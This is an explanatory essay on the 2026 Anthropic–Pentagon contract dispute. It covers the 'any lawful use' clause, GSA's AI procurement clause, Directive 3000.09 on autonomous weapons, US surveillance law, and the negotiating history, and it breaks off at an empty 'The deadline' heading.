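Hegseth wanted the military to have the newest AI models. In the January 9, 2026 memorandum *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), he told the CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, to arrange with suppliers for new models to reach the military within 30 days of their public release. He also ordered an "any lawful use" clause to be put into the Pentagon's AI contracts. According to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), the Pentagon issued two related memoranda the same day, and Hegseth followed them with a speech on January 12.

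### The order of January 9

Hegseth wanted an "AI-first" force. He named seven priority projects, including GenAI.mil and a network of agents for battle management that would reach "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A new board would have the power to waive any requirement not set by statute.

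The contract clause appears under a heading about clarifying "Responsible AI" that ends "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The term usually means developing and using AI with attention to safety, fairness and accountability. Hegseth instead required that models have no ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers and that they be "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

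He then gave three orders. The CDAO had 90 days to set benchmarks for "model objectivity", which would become a main criterion for choosing models. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment had 180 days, until July 8, 2026, to put standard "any lawful use" language into "any DoW contract through which AI services are procured". The CDAO also had to bring the Pentagon's existing AI policies into line with the memorandum.

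Hegseth's order made no exception for small contracts, unclassified work or agreements already in force, although a buyer normally needs the supplier's consent to change a signed agreement. He did not draft the clause or explain who would decide what is lawful if a supplier disagreed with the Pentagon. The Pentagon does not seem to have published standard wording by the July deadline, so the phrase's meaning depends largely on what each company signed.

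In the fall of 2025, Pentagon negotiators told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Hegseth's memorandum later made their position a rule for every supplier. After that, exempting Anthropic would have meant departing from the secretary's written order.

A supplier could sign an "any lawful use" clause and still train its model to refuse some lawful requests, so usage policies and ideological tuning are separate problems. But Hegseth treated both as ideology, and in February he called Anthropic's position the "ideological whims of Big Tech". That description was at best partial, because the disagreement was also about reliability and surveillance law.

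### The Pentagon's case

In a public post on February 27, Hegseth mainly argued that the president and the American people should decide the future of the armed forces, not "unelected tech executives". He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Voters can replace a president and Congress can refuse to fund a war, but neither can remove Dario Amodei as Anthropic's chief executive.

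Amodei accepted much of this. In his statement of February 26, he wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. "Veto" was also too strong a word, because Anthropic could neither see nor block what military users did with Claude. Still, a contractual limit restrains a customer that intends to honor it. Military lawyers would have to consider Anthropic's terms as well as the law before approving an operation.

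Emil Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a meeting on December 4, 2025, that it would have to call the company "in real time" for an exception to one of the two restrictions. A commander with minutes to respond to an attack could hardly wait for a company's answer. Michael cited the conversation to support his claim that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in operations.

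Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the same conversation as an offer by Anthropic to allow exceptions. In her August order's account of the facts, she found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operational decisions beyond its usage policy. The two descriptions are compatible, since Anthropic may have meant the phone call as a concession and the Pentagon could reasonably have found it unworkable. The parties could have written emergency exceptions into the contract, but nobody can foresee every emergency. "Any lawful use" can also be unclear, since lawyers disagree about what the law allows, but the Pentagon can ask its own lawyers without consulting a supplier.

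There is also a practical argument for settling the terms early, because a model is hard to remove once many systems depend on it. When the Pentagon turned against Anthropic, it gave itself about six months to stop using Claude. A dispute over terms during that time could leave it without a tool its staff relied on. But this argument doesn't show that the terms should be unlimited. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch from Claude if it wanted a different supplier. In the January memorandum, Hegseth also ordered program managers to build AI systems from parts they could replace quickly. If they succeed, the Pentagon will depend less on any one developer.

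A uniform clause would also keep different suppliers' limits from conflicting. In 2025, OpenAI's policies forbade weapons development, while Anthropic had two restrictions of its own. If a military system passed a task from one company's model to another's, each step would have to satisfy a different set of rules. The Pentagon could not expect staff using GenAI.mil to remember every set, and its 30-day target for new models leaves little time to negotiate over each release. But it could also solve this problem by writing one list of restrictions that applied to every supplier.

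Hegseth's last argument was that no other vendor had complained. According to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, he said when he met Amodei on February 24 that the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from that have never raised" Anthropic's concerns. The court treated her account of the meeting as undisputed. Having other vendors is a good reason for a buyer to reject one seller's terms, but their silence is weak evidence that Claude is reliable enough for an autonomous weapon, because a rival may stay silent for commercial reasons. Hegseth also called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", so he apparently didn't regard the other models as perfect substitutes.

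The weakest part of the Pentagon's case is its lack of examples of harm from the existing terms. Judge Lin's account of the dispute mentions no operation that either of Anthropic's restrictions had held up. An Anthropic executive said in a sworn declaration that, apart from the talks about usage terms, government customers had given only positive feedback on Claude's performance. The Pentagon was therefore asking for protection against a future problem, which was a reasonable request and is common in military planning.

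### Software licenses and missiles

Software companies usually keep ownership of their programs and sell licenses to use them under certain conditions. Federal purchasing rules have long directed agencies to accept the license a company offers to the public, unless it conflicts with federal law or fails to meet the government's needs. This saves both sides from negotiating a special contract for each program.

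Agencies override some common license terms. For example, they cannot promise to cover a supplier's legal losses without limit, because that could commit money that Congress has not provided. They also tend to reject automatic renewals and terms that would send disputes to a state court. These changes protect the government's money and legal position but do not usually affect what it may do with the software.

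Anthropic's restrictions do not resemble the terms that agencies strike out for legal reasons. Under the ordinary rules, the Pentagon could better argue that a license with those limits did not meet its needs, which is largely for the Pentagon to judge. It could then ask for different terms or buy something else. The 2025 prototype agreements left both sides free to bargain anyway. The demand for "any lawful use" is therefore unusually broad, but legitimate in a negotiation.

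People who side with the Pentagon often compare Anthropic to a missile maker, which does not choose targets. The comparison works well as an argument about authority. Few people would want a defense contractor to decide which enemy bases the Air Force may bomb, and knowing how to build a weapon does not give a company special insight into when a country should use it.

The missile comparison works less well as a description of the product. A missile maker builds to a military specification and tests the missile for the job it will do, whereas Claude is a general-purpose product. Anthropic's warning about lethal autonomous warfare is similar to a missile maker telling the buyer the range and conditions in which the missile works. The surveillance restriction is closer to a missile maker choosing the targets, because it would apply even if the model performed perfectly.

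A missile's operating limits also differ from a license in their legal effect. Firing a missile beyond its rated range is risky but does not normally break a contract, whereas a commander who ignored Anthropic's usage policy would put the government, or its prime contractor, in breach. The Pentagon could accept Anthropic's technical warnings as advice and still object to a contract that made them binding.

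### The clause for civilian agencies

For a few months in 2026, "any lawful use" seemed likely to become the rule for civilian agencies too. GSA, the government's purchasing agency, released a draft contract clause on March 6, according to Crowell's *AI for Government* (2026). That was a week after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The draft is dated February, so GSA probably began work on it before the dispute led to that order.

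GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have required a contractor to give the government an irrevocable license to use its AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. The system "must not refuse" to produce an answer or analysis because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". The clause would have overridden any conflicting terms in the company's own commercial agreements.

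GSA's draft went further than Hegseth in one respect, since it tried to rule out refusals by the product as well as limits in the contract. But the supplier would not have had to retrain its model or change its weights. A company would presumably have had to switch off a filter that enforced its usage policy, but could have kept refusals trained into the model. The draft also allowed an agency and a contractor to revise the license when the agency placed an order, so an AI developer could have negotiated restrictions on a particular job if the agency was willing.

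The clause would have been awkward for companies that build products on another company's model. The law firm Baker Botts gave the example of a 200-person company selling a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have to guarantee that its AI supplier followed the clause, even though it had accepted the supplier's standard online terms and could not change them.

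*Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026), an April 2 letter from the advocacy group ARI, expressed "grave concerns" about several changes, including the license. It conceded that "any lawful use" may "sound reasonable". GSA had by then postponed the clause and extended the comment deadline to April 3, as GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reported.

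GSA published a new draft on June 17 without the broad license. Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the draft would let the government use a model only for the purposes and work defined in the contract or order. An agency that bought a model to summarize benefit claims could not use the same license to search Americans' phone records, even if a court would allow the search. PSC (2026), a trade group for government contractors, welcomed the narrower license in August but asked for more changes.

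According to Alston Privacy, some speakers at a public session in July said the clause still overrode standard commercial licenses and might conflict with a federal law that favors buying commercial products on commercial terms. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that complained about the treatment of open-source AI and the requirement for "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule altogether.

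GSA issued the final clause in late September as a "class deviation", a change to its purchasing rules that can take effect before formal rulemaking. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported that contracting officers could use the clause immediately and that it would take effect on October 19. Will did not report a return to the "any lawful Government purpose" license, so the narrower version probably survived. GSA still has to go through formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, and has not announced dates.

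The clause still overrides a contractor's policies and terms of service where they conflict with it, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. This matters less when the license covers only the contracted work. For example, a usage policy that forbids mass surveillance would not conflict with a contract for summarizing documents, though it could conflict with a contract for surveillance.

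GSA also softened the language on ideology, which had resembled Hegseth's condition about "tuning". A contractor must now make "reasonable efforts" to have its model prioritize accuracy and objectivity, but the government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content". Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, greeted the removal of most references to "unbiased AI principles" with "Hallelujah" (Will 2026, *'Hallelujah'*). Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worried that officials could reject a supplier by labeling content they disliked as ideological.

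On October 27, eight days after the clause took effect, GSA expanded its agreement with Anthropic. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported that agencies would get 40 percent off Claude usage, with no minimum purchase. Anthropic remained in the civilian market despite refusing to accept "any lawful use" at the Pentagon.

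## What does existing law forbid on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance?

An "any lawful use" clause restricts the military only as much as existing law does. No statute or treaty bans the United States from using autonomous weapons as a class, and the most detailed rules on them are in the Pentagon's own policy. Several laws restrict surveillance of Americans, but Congress passed the main ones before companies sold phone locations in bulk, and intelligence agencies maintain that they can buy such data without a warrant.

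### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. A weapon that a person supervises and can stop still counts as autonomous if it doesn't need that person's approval to fire. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

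Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous depends on how precisely the operator chose the target. A missile sent against one particular column of tanks is semi-autonomous, but a drone sent to destroy any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because a type of target does not count as a specific group. The software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find, identify and rank possible targets and time the shot, as long as an operator keeps control over which targets to attack. A language model that ranked targets for an officer to choose from would therefore probably not make a weapon autonomous, even if the officer nearly always took its first suggestion.

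Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complained that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means and called for an update to the Pentagon's definitions. Anthropic's restriction on lethal autonomous warfare "without human oversight" is similarly unclear. A weapon that fires by itself while a person watches, ready to stop it, is autonomous under the Pentagon's directive but might have enough oversight to satisfy Anthropic's restriction.

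The directive requires both kinds of weapon to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the Pentagon for keeping this phrase from the 2012 version without clarifying it, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that "appropriate" still has no clear definition.

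The phrase also applies to weapons that by definition fire without approval, so it cannot mean that a person must approve every shot. A commander could instead exercise judgment beforehand, by deciding where to release a weapon, for how long and against what. This reading fits the directive's other requirements that a weapon complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended and, if it can't, stop or get further instructions.

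Some vagueness is justified. A ship's crew may have only seconds to shoot down an incoming missile, so the right amount of human involvement is very different than for a drone hunting people in a city. But the vagueness also leaves the Pentagon to decide how much human judgment is appropriate for each weapon.

The directive is more demanding about testing. It requires realistic trials against an enemy who adapts, training for operators, and a clear way for them to switch functions off. If Anthropic is right that nobody has tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare, connecting it to a weapon without testing it first would violate the Pentagon's own policy. However, the Pentagon decides how much risk to accept after testing. The directive's stated goal is to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not to the lowest possible level.

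### Senior review and its exceptions

Most new kinds of autonomous weapon need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the second-highest military officer) must approve both times. Before development, the third official is the under secretary for research and engineering, which is Emil Michael's post. Before fielding, it is the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, whom Hegseth told to write the "any lawful use" clause.

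Before development, the reviewers check that the design allows for human judgment, accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and has a testing plan and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they check the test results, the operators' training and a full legal review. The reviewers and the members of the working group that advises them all work for the Pentagon.

Several types of weapon do not need this review:

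- Semi-autonomous weapons.
- Supervised defenses that protect bases, crewed vehicles or ships from sudden or massed attacks, and similar defenses for uncrewed vehicles. They may select only equipment as targets, such as incoming missiles, and not people.
- Weapons that act on equipment with non-lethal, non-kinetic force, meaning that they do not physically strike it.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". The waiver covers only the review, so the directive's requirements for testing and human judgment would still apply. But the directive does not cover some military technology, including cyber weapons and unarmed drones. It also binds only the Pentagon. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, points out that the directive does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones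 abroad.

The directive regulates autonomous weapons without banning any of them. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 version, said it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

It is hard to tell how strict the review is in practice. No weapon appears to have been reviewed under the old version. Breaking Defense (2023) suggested that either no proposed weapon had been both autonomous and lethal enough to need the review, or the Pentagon had waived it for any that were. Later that year a spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The Pentagon was still disclosing little in June 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons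 policy* (2026). Some secrecy is understandable, since an enemy could learn what to expect from a list of reviewed weapons, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the review has ever blocked a weapon.

There is some evidence that the Pentagon does not always follow its related policies. In October 2026, GAO, Congress's audit office, reported on AI projects that included target-recognition weapons. Officials said the projects did not always closely follow the Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). Directive 3000.09 requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the Pentagon's responsible AI strategy, but the officials' account does not prove that any project broke the directive.

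### The order to rewrite the directive

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered Hegseth on June 5 to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by September 3. The update is meant to ensure that the Pentagon adopts AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", and Hegseth must review the directive every year as AI improves. Trump did not tell him whether to keep or remove the human-judgment standard.

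The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text is presumably still in force. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, had warned Hegseth in a letter that a rapid update could put US service members and allies at risk. Gallego asked what the Pentagon would do to limit the danger if it fielded weapons faster, shortened their testing or gave commanders less ability to exercise judgment.

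Testing could weaken even without a rewrite. The Pentagon's office for operational testing sets standards for trials of autonomous weapons and approves some of the test plans. According to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds in its 2026 request.

Hegseth can change the 2023 directive without a vote in Congress, although a Senate committee has approved a bill that would put its review process into law. A supplier that accepted "any lawful use" because it found the directive reassuring would have no say in the next version, unless its contract locked in the 2023 text. The directive is also an internal policy, so it is debatable whether a use that violated only the directive would be unlawful. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon reduces this uncertainty by naming specific laws and policies.

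### The law of armed conflict

The law of armed conflict, also called the law of war, binds the United States whatever the Pentagon's policies are. It comes from treaties and from customary law, which consists of rules that states have long followed and treat as binding. Attackers must distinguish soldiers and military objects from civilians and civilian objects. They must take feasible precautions to reduce civilian harm, and they must not attack if they expect that harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage.

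These rules apply to autonomous weapons as they do to any other means of attack. A weapon that nobody can aim at a specific military target is unlawful, so a model that could not tell a soldier from a farmer could not lawfully choose whom to shoot in a village. The same model might be lawful in a weapon that fires only at warships in an empty stretch of ocean, where it would have far fewer chances to harm civilians by mistake.

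The law of war places duties on people, since a model cannot be put on trial. Defense Department Directive 3000.09 therefore requires those who authorize, direct or operate an autonomous weapon to follow that law. They can do this only if they know roughly how the weapon will behave, which is hard to predict when it relies on a language model that may respond differently to the same input.

The law of armed conflict already addresses much of Anthropic's concern about reliability, but it sets no maximum error rate. For US weapons, the Pentagon normally decides, with advice from its lawyers, whether a weapon is accurate enough for a particular place and target. Anthropic's restriction would stop the military from using Claude in this way even if the Pentagon judged the model accurate enough.

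### The laws on watching Americans

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches, and the government usually needs a judge's warrant to search someone's home or phone. But in two cases from the 1970s, the Supreme Court held that this protection does not cover some records that people share with a third party, such as a bank or telephone company. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine.

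The court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), ruling that police needed a warrant to demand seven days of a suspect's past phone locations from a phone company. The justices were concerned that such records let the government reconstruct almost anyone's movements cheaply and long after the fact. They did not decide whether an agency needs a warrant when it buys location data on the open market.

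The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) governs much of agencies' spying inside the United States to learn about foreign powers. It generally requires an order from a special court to wiretap someone in the country. Section 702, added later, lets agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate order for each person. Agencies had nearly 300,000 such targets, according to the *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed in the D.C. Circuit by the ACLU and CDT, two civil liberties groups that supported Anthropic. The collection also picks up messages from Americans in touch with the targets, and analysts can search these without a warrant.

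Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, governs intelligence work that FISA does not cover, most of it abroad. Collection under the order does not require court approval. Its targets are mainly foreigners, but Americans' messages often pass through or are stored on computers in other countries. The ACLU and CDT cite a December 2013 Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, was gathering almost 5 billion phone location records a day, including some from Americans' phones.

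The Pentagon also has its own rules for intelligence work involving "US persons", mainly citizens and permanent residents. Under a 2016 manual, its staff may deliberately collect publicly available information about a US person if they reasonably believe that a Pentagon function requires it. The manual counts information as publicly available if anyone can buy or subscribe to it. This description comes from the ACLU and CDT, which are arguing for stricter limits but quote the manual's wording on both points.

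### Data that agencies can buy

Many phone apps record their users' locations. Data brokers buy the records, combine them with information from websites and credit bureaus, and sell the result. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 requires the government to get a warrant, court order or subpoena to demand certain data from phone and internet companies, but the act does not apply to data brokers. The Pentagon maintains that FISA does not cover its purchases either, so an agency can buy location records that it would need a warrant to demand from a phone company.

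The Pentagon has used this gap to buy phone and internet data. In a 2021 memo, its Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged buying location data from American smartphones for two and a half years. It kept the US records in a separate database, and staff needed only internal approval to search them. Special Operations Command bought Locate X, a tool that lets a user draw a shape on a map, see which phones were inside it and follow one of them elsewhere. Other military customers bought data from a company whose sources included a weather app, a Muslim prayer app and dating apps. The NSA has bought records that can reveal which websites Americans visit.

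The agencies have a legal argument for this. According to the ACLU and CDT, the Defense Intelligence Agency called *Carpenter* a "narrow" decision that did not address purchases or national security. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the intelligence agencies, suggested that a broker could consent to a sale on its own, and that intelligence collection might be a "special need" exempt from the usual warrant rule. This position makes some sense, because it would be odd if a foreign government or an advertiser could buy data that US intelligence could not.

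The opposing argument is that *Carpenter* was about what location records reveal, which is the same whether an agency buys them or demands them. The intelligence director's office conceded that the government "would never have been permitted" to make billions of people carry tracking devices, and wrote that commercial data "can be misused to pry into private lives". Under its 2024 policy, agencies are to limit their collection of sensitive personal data as far as is feasible and their missions allow.

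### Building a million profiles

Suppose a military intelligence agency wants to find people in an American city who might be helping a foreign government. It uses a language model to build a profile of each of the city's million adults from data that is publicly available or for sale.

1. The agency buys a year of phone locations from a broker. The Stored Communications Act does not apply to the broker, and in the Pentagon's view neither does FISA. The Fourth Amendment might apply if a court extended *Carpenter* to purchases, but the agency's lawyers would probably say that it doesn't. The Pentagon's manual counts the data as publicly available, so staff need a reasonable belief that their work requires it. If the agency buys a worldwide dataset, it may even say that it did not collect the Americans' records intentionally.

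2. It gathers the residents' public social media posts. Reading what someone has published is not normally a search under the Fourth Amendment, so no warrant is necessary. But the Privacy Act of 1974 limits the records that agencies keep about how Americans use their First Amendment rights, such as speech and worship. An agency needs permission from a statute or the person concerned, or the record must be part of authorized law enforcement. This is probably the most serious legal obstacle to the project, and the agency would have to argue that one of the exceptions applied.

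3. It adds property deeds, court filings and other public records. Anyone can inspect these, and the agency again needs only a reason connected with its work.

4. The model joins the three sets. A phone that spends every night at one address probably belongs to someone who lives there, and a deed may supply the name. The posts and daytime locations can then show the person's job, friends, religion and politics. No new collection takes place, so the rules on collection have little to add. The Supreme Court has not ruled that combining lawfully obtained records is itself a search, though its concern in *Carpenter* about detailed histories of people's movements could support such a ruling.

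5. An analyst asks for a list of residents who resemble known foreign agents. The Constitution forbids the agency to single people out for their religion or opinions, but a model might do so indirectly by giving weight to visits to a mosque or a political meeting. It might also match a phone to the wrong person. None of the surveillance laws sets a required accuracy for such a match.

6. A resident on the list wants to challenge it. The resident probably never learns about the list. Courts have dismissed surveillance cases because the people suing could not show that the government had watched them, or because the government invoked its privilege to protect state secrets.

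The agencies read the law as allowing them to obtain each source of data without a warrant, but the finished profiles reveal much more than any single source. An analyst who spent one hour on each profile would need about 500 years of full-time work to write a million. Conventional software could already match phones to addresses, but a language model can also read the posts and court filings and write the profile.

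### Do the two restrictions add anything to the law?

One view is that the law makes Anthropic's restrictions redundant. If building the million profiles violates the Fourth Amendment or the Privacy Act, it is not a "lawful use" and the Pentagon's clause does not permit it. Trump's June memorandum also forbids national security agencies to use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" and makes commanders responsible for compliance. On this view, if some profiling is lawful, Congress has chosen not to forbid it, and a software company should not do so in its place.

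The memorandum adds little protection of its own. Its ban on unlawful surveillance forbids only what the law already forbids, and under a standard provision, nobody can use the memorandum to enforce rights against the government. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC called the memorandum's references to constitutional rights "lip service".

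Amodei argued in February that AI-driven mass surveillance is legal only because the law "has not yet caught up" with AI. The dates of the statutes partly support him. In 1986, Congress could hardly have decided whether to let agencies buy a year of data on a whole city's movements, because nobody was selling it. His argument is weaker for recent years, because the purchases have been publicly known since at least 2020 and Congress could have banned them.

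What the law forbids in practice also depends on who interprets it. After the September 11 attacks, government lawyers secretly approved an NSA program of warrantless wiretapping. For years the government also used a law about "relevant" business records to collect records of nearly every American phone call. The ACLU and CDT cite both cases to argue that "lawful" can mean whatever the executive branch's lawyers have privately accepted. The cases show that the public can wait years to learn how the government has interpreted a law, but they are old and unusually notorious, so they aren't evidence that Pentagon lawyers routinely approve unlawful surveillance.

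Anthropic's surveillance restriction therefore probably adds to existing law, because it would forbid the million profiles even if every step were legal. But it is much narrower than a general ban on watching Americans. The ACLU and CDT cite reporting that Anthropic did not object to the use of its models on information collected under FISA, which can include Americans' messages to foreigners.

The weapons restriction overlaps more with existing rules, because Directive 3000.09 and the law of armed conflict already require testing, legal review and care for civilians. The main difference is that the Pentagon could not waive or rewrite the restriction without Anthropic's agreement, or satisfy it by finding the model reliable enough.

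If the restrictions only repeated existing law, the Pentagon would lose few military options by accepting them. It could still object that a supplier might then accuse it of breaking a contract over a legal question its own lawyers had already settled.

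## Why did Anthropic and the Pentagon fail to agree?

Anthropic and the Pentagon negotiated from the fall of 2025 until March 4, 2026. On the last day they apparently disagreed about only a few words in a clause on collecting Americans' data in bulk, but Hegseth had already signed the supply-chain-risk designation. The best evidence about the talks is a set of emails between Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, made public in a court filing on June 30, 2026. Much of the other evidence comes from declarations and interviews that each side gave after the relationship had broken down, so both had reasons to present themselves well.

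### What Anthropic gave up

The talks began with the plan to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted a term letting the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the ones on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

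*Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026) includes a transcript of a podcast interview in which Michael recalled taking over the Pentagon's AI work and reading its existing contracts. He said he found "25 pages of restrictions", which ruled out using AI to manage a battle or defend against a missile attack. He was talking to a friendly audience and may have exaggerated, but his claim that the contracts were restrictive is believable because Anthropic's policy for ordinary customers forbids much of what a military does.

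To answer the charge that it wanted a veto, Anthropic also offered to state that the license would not give it "any right to control or veto lawful Department of War operational decision-making". Sarah Heck, its head of policy, quoted this wording in a sworn declaration. On paper, the offer met Hegseth's main complaint, but the two restrictions would still have bound the Pentagon as terms of the contract.

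### The emails of January

Michael and Amodei started exchanging emails and draft contract language on December 4, 2025. The talks then stalled for weeks, partly because Amodei was ill, according to *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic’s Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart* (Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban, 2026). On January 14, Michael wrote that he was "hoping that we are closer to engaging with your revised POV". Amodei replied the next day, defending the same restrictions in detail.

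The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) quotes Michael calling them "just not workable" and offering Anthropic "one more chance to align on core principles". He also refused to treat defensive weapons differently from offensive ones, writing that the Pentagon saw "no distinction" between them. The same hardware can often serve both purposes, as when a drone protects a base or attacks one, but the Pentagon's own Directive 3000.09 makes a similar distinction when it exempts some supervised defenses of bases and ships from senior review. The two sides could have borrowed that wording for their contract.

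Amodei objected to "all lawful uses" mainly because US law permits some surveillance of Americans. A promise to obey the law would not rule out the detailed profiles of citizens that he warned about (Fortune, 2026).

### The phone call during a missile attack

The Pentagon relied heavily on a remark Anthropic's leaders allegedly made at a December 4 meeting. Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* gives two accounts of what seems to be the same conversation. Pentagon officials asked whether Anthropic's restriction on autonomous weapons would stop the company from helping defend the country against incoming missiles. People familiar with the administration's view said Amodei told them to check with Anthropic during the attack. People familiar with Anthropic's view said the company had offered an exception for missile defense. An Anthropic spokesman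 called the administration's version "patently false" and said that every draft Anthropic proposed would have let Claude support missile defense.

Michael has told the story at least three times. The details vary, but in each version Anthropic suggests a phone call or a case-by-case exception. In a court declaration of March 24, he said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call "in real time" for an exception to one of the restrictions. In a post on X, he wrote that 15 witnesses had heard Amodei say he "would consider an exception" for a missile attack that would kill millions of Americans. In the podcast interview, the threat was a Chinese hypersonic missile that the Pentagon had two minutes to shoot down. He said Anthropic's answer was "call me" and that 20 people were listening.

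Heck swore that neither she nor any other Anthropic employee had said the company "wanted that kind of role", according to AIChief. Michael replied that she had not been in the room and had joined only 20 minutes of four months of talks. If he is right, her denial is weak evidence about what Amodei said on December 4, but better evidence about Anthropic's formal position, since a head of policy would normally know what her company was proposing in writing.

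The Pentagon may have mistaken an offer from Amodei for a demand. Michael himself recalled that when he described a drone swarm attacking a base full of sleeping soldiers, Anthropic answered, "I think we could work on that". That sounds more like negotiating exceptions than insisting on approving each use.

A contract that clearly allowed missile defense would have made the phone call unnecessary. Michael complained that the older contracts forbade missile defense. This doesn't contradict the spokesman, who was talking about Anthropic's proposals for a new contract.

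### The question about the Maduro raid

On January 3, 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. In February, Gioino (2026) wrote in *Trump team livid about Dario Amodei’s principled stand* that Anthropic had reportedly raised concerns about the use of Claude in the raid.

Michael told the California court that an unnamed Anthropic executive, talking to a software vendor, had questioned the use of the company's technology in a military operation. Anthropic put press reports into the D.C. Circuit's record that identified the vendor as Palantir and the operation as the Maduro raid, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026).

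According to the Pentagon, the question was a warning. Michael wrote that it "raised material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to stop working". He also wrote that Anthropic's terms "clearly permitted" the use. That helps explain the Pentagon's alarm, because if a supplier objects to a use its own terms allow, agreeing on terms will not end the objections.

Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had assured the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object. Judge Lin noted that the administrative record does not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's ability to do the work, law or morality, or something else. Michael did not name anything Anthropic had done to stop the use. A company that cannot see how its customer uses its product has ordinary reasons to ask a business partner about it. Still, most militaries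 would be uneasy to learn that a supplier was asking about a secret raid.

The Pentagon also worried about depending on Anthropic. In *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, Ma (2026) reported Michael's recollection of when defense leaders realized how indispensable the company was and that they might lose access. In the podcast interview, Michael said the Pentagon was "single-threaded on this one vendor" and that he needed time to bring in others. This gave the Pentagon a reason to keep talking to a company it no longer trusted.

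### The argument goes public

Both sides also made their case in public. In January Amodei published an essay that called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI in democracies and discussed surveillance and autonomous weapons. Hegseth said the Pentagon would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars", which news reports linked to the talks. On February 12 Amodei gave an interview to the New York Times on the same subject. In their emails, Amodei and Michael both wrote about the "noise", and Amodei complained about public statements by "senior administration officials".

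Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (February 15, 2026) quoted one such official saying that the Pentagon was considering ending its relationship with Anthropic. The Pentagon was pressing all four frontier developers to allow their AI to be used for every lawful purpose, including weapons development, intelligence collection and battlefield operations.

At 10:27 that Sunday night, Amodei emailed Michael "a few points of clarification". He thought "some of our intent may have gotten lost" in the exchanges over legal language, according to Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026). The two men were still working on the contract while an official told reporters that the Pentagon might walk away.

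### The deadline

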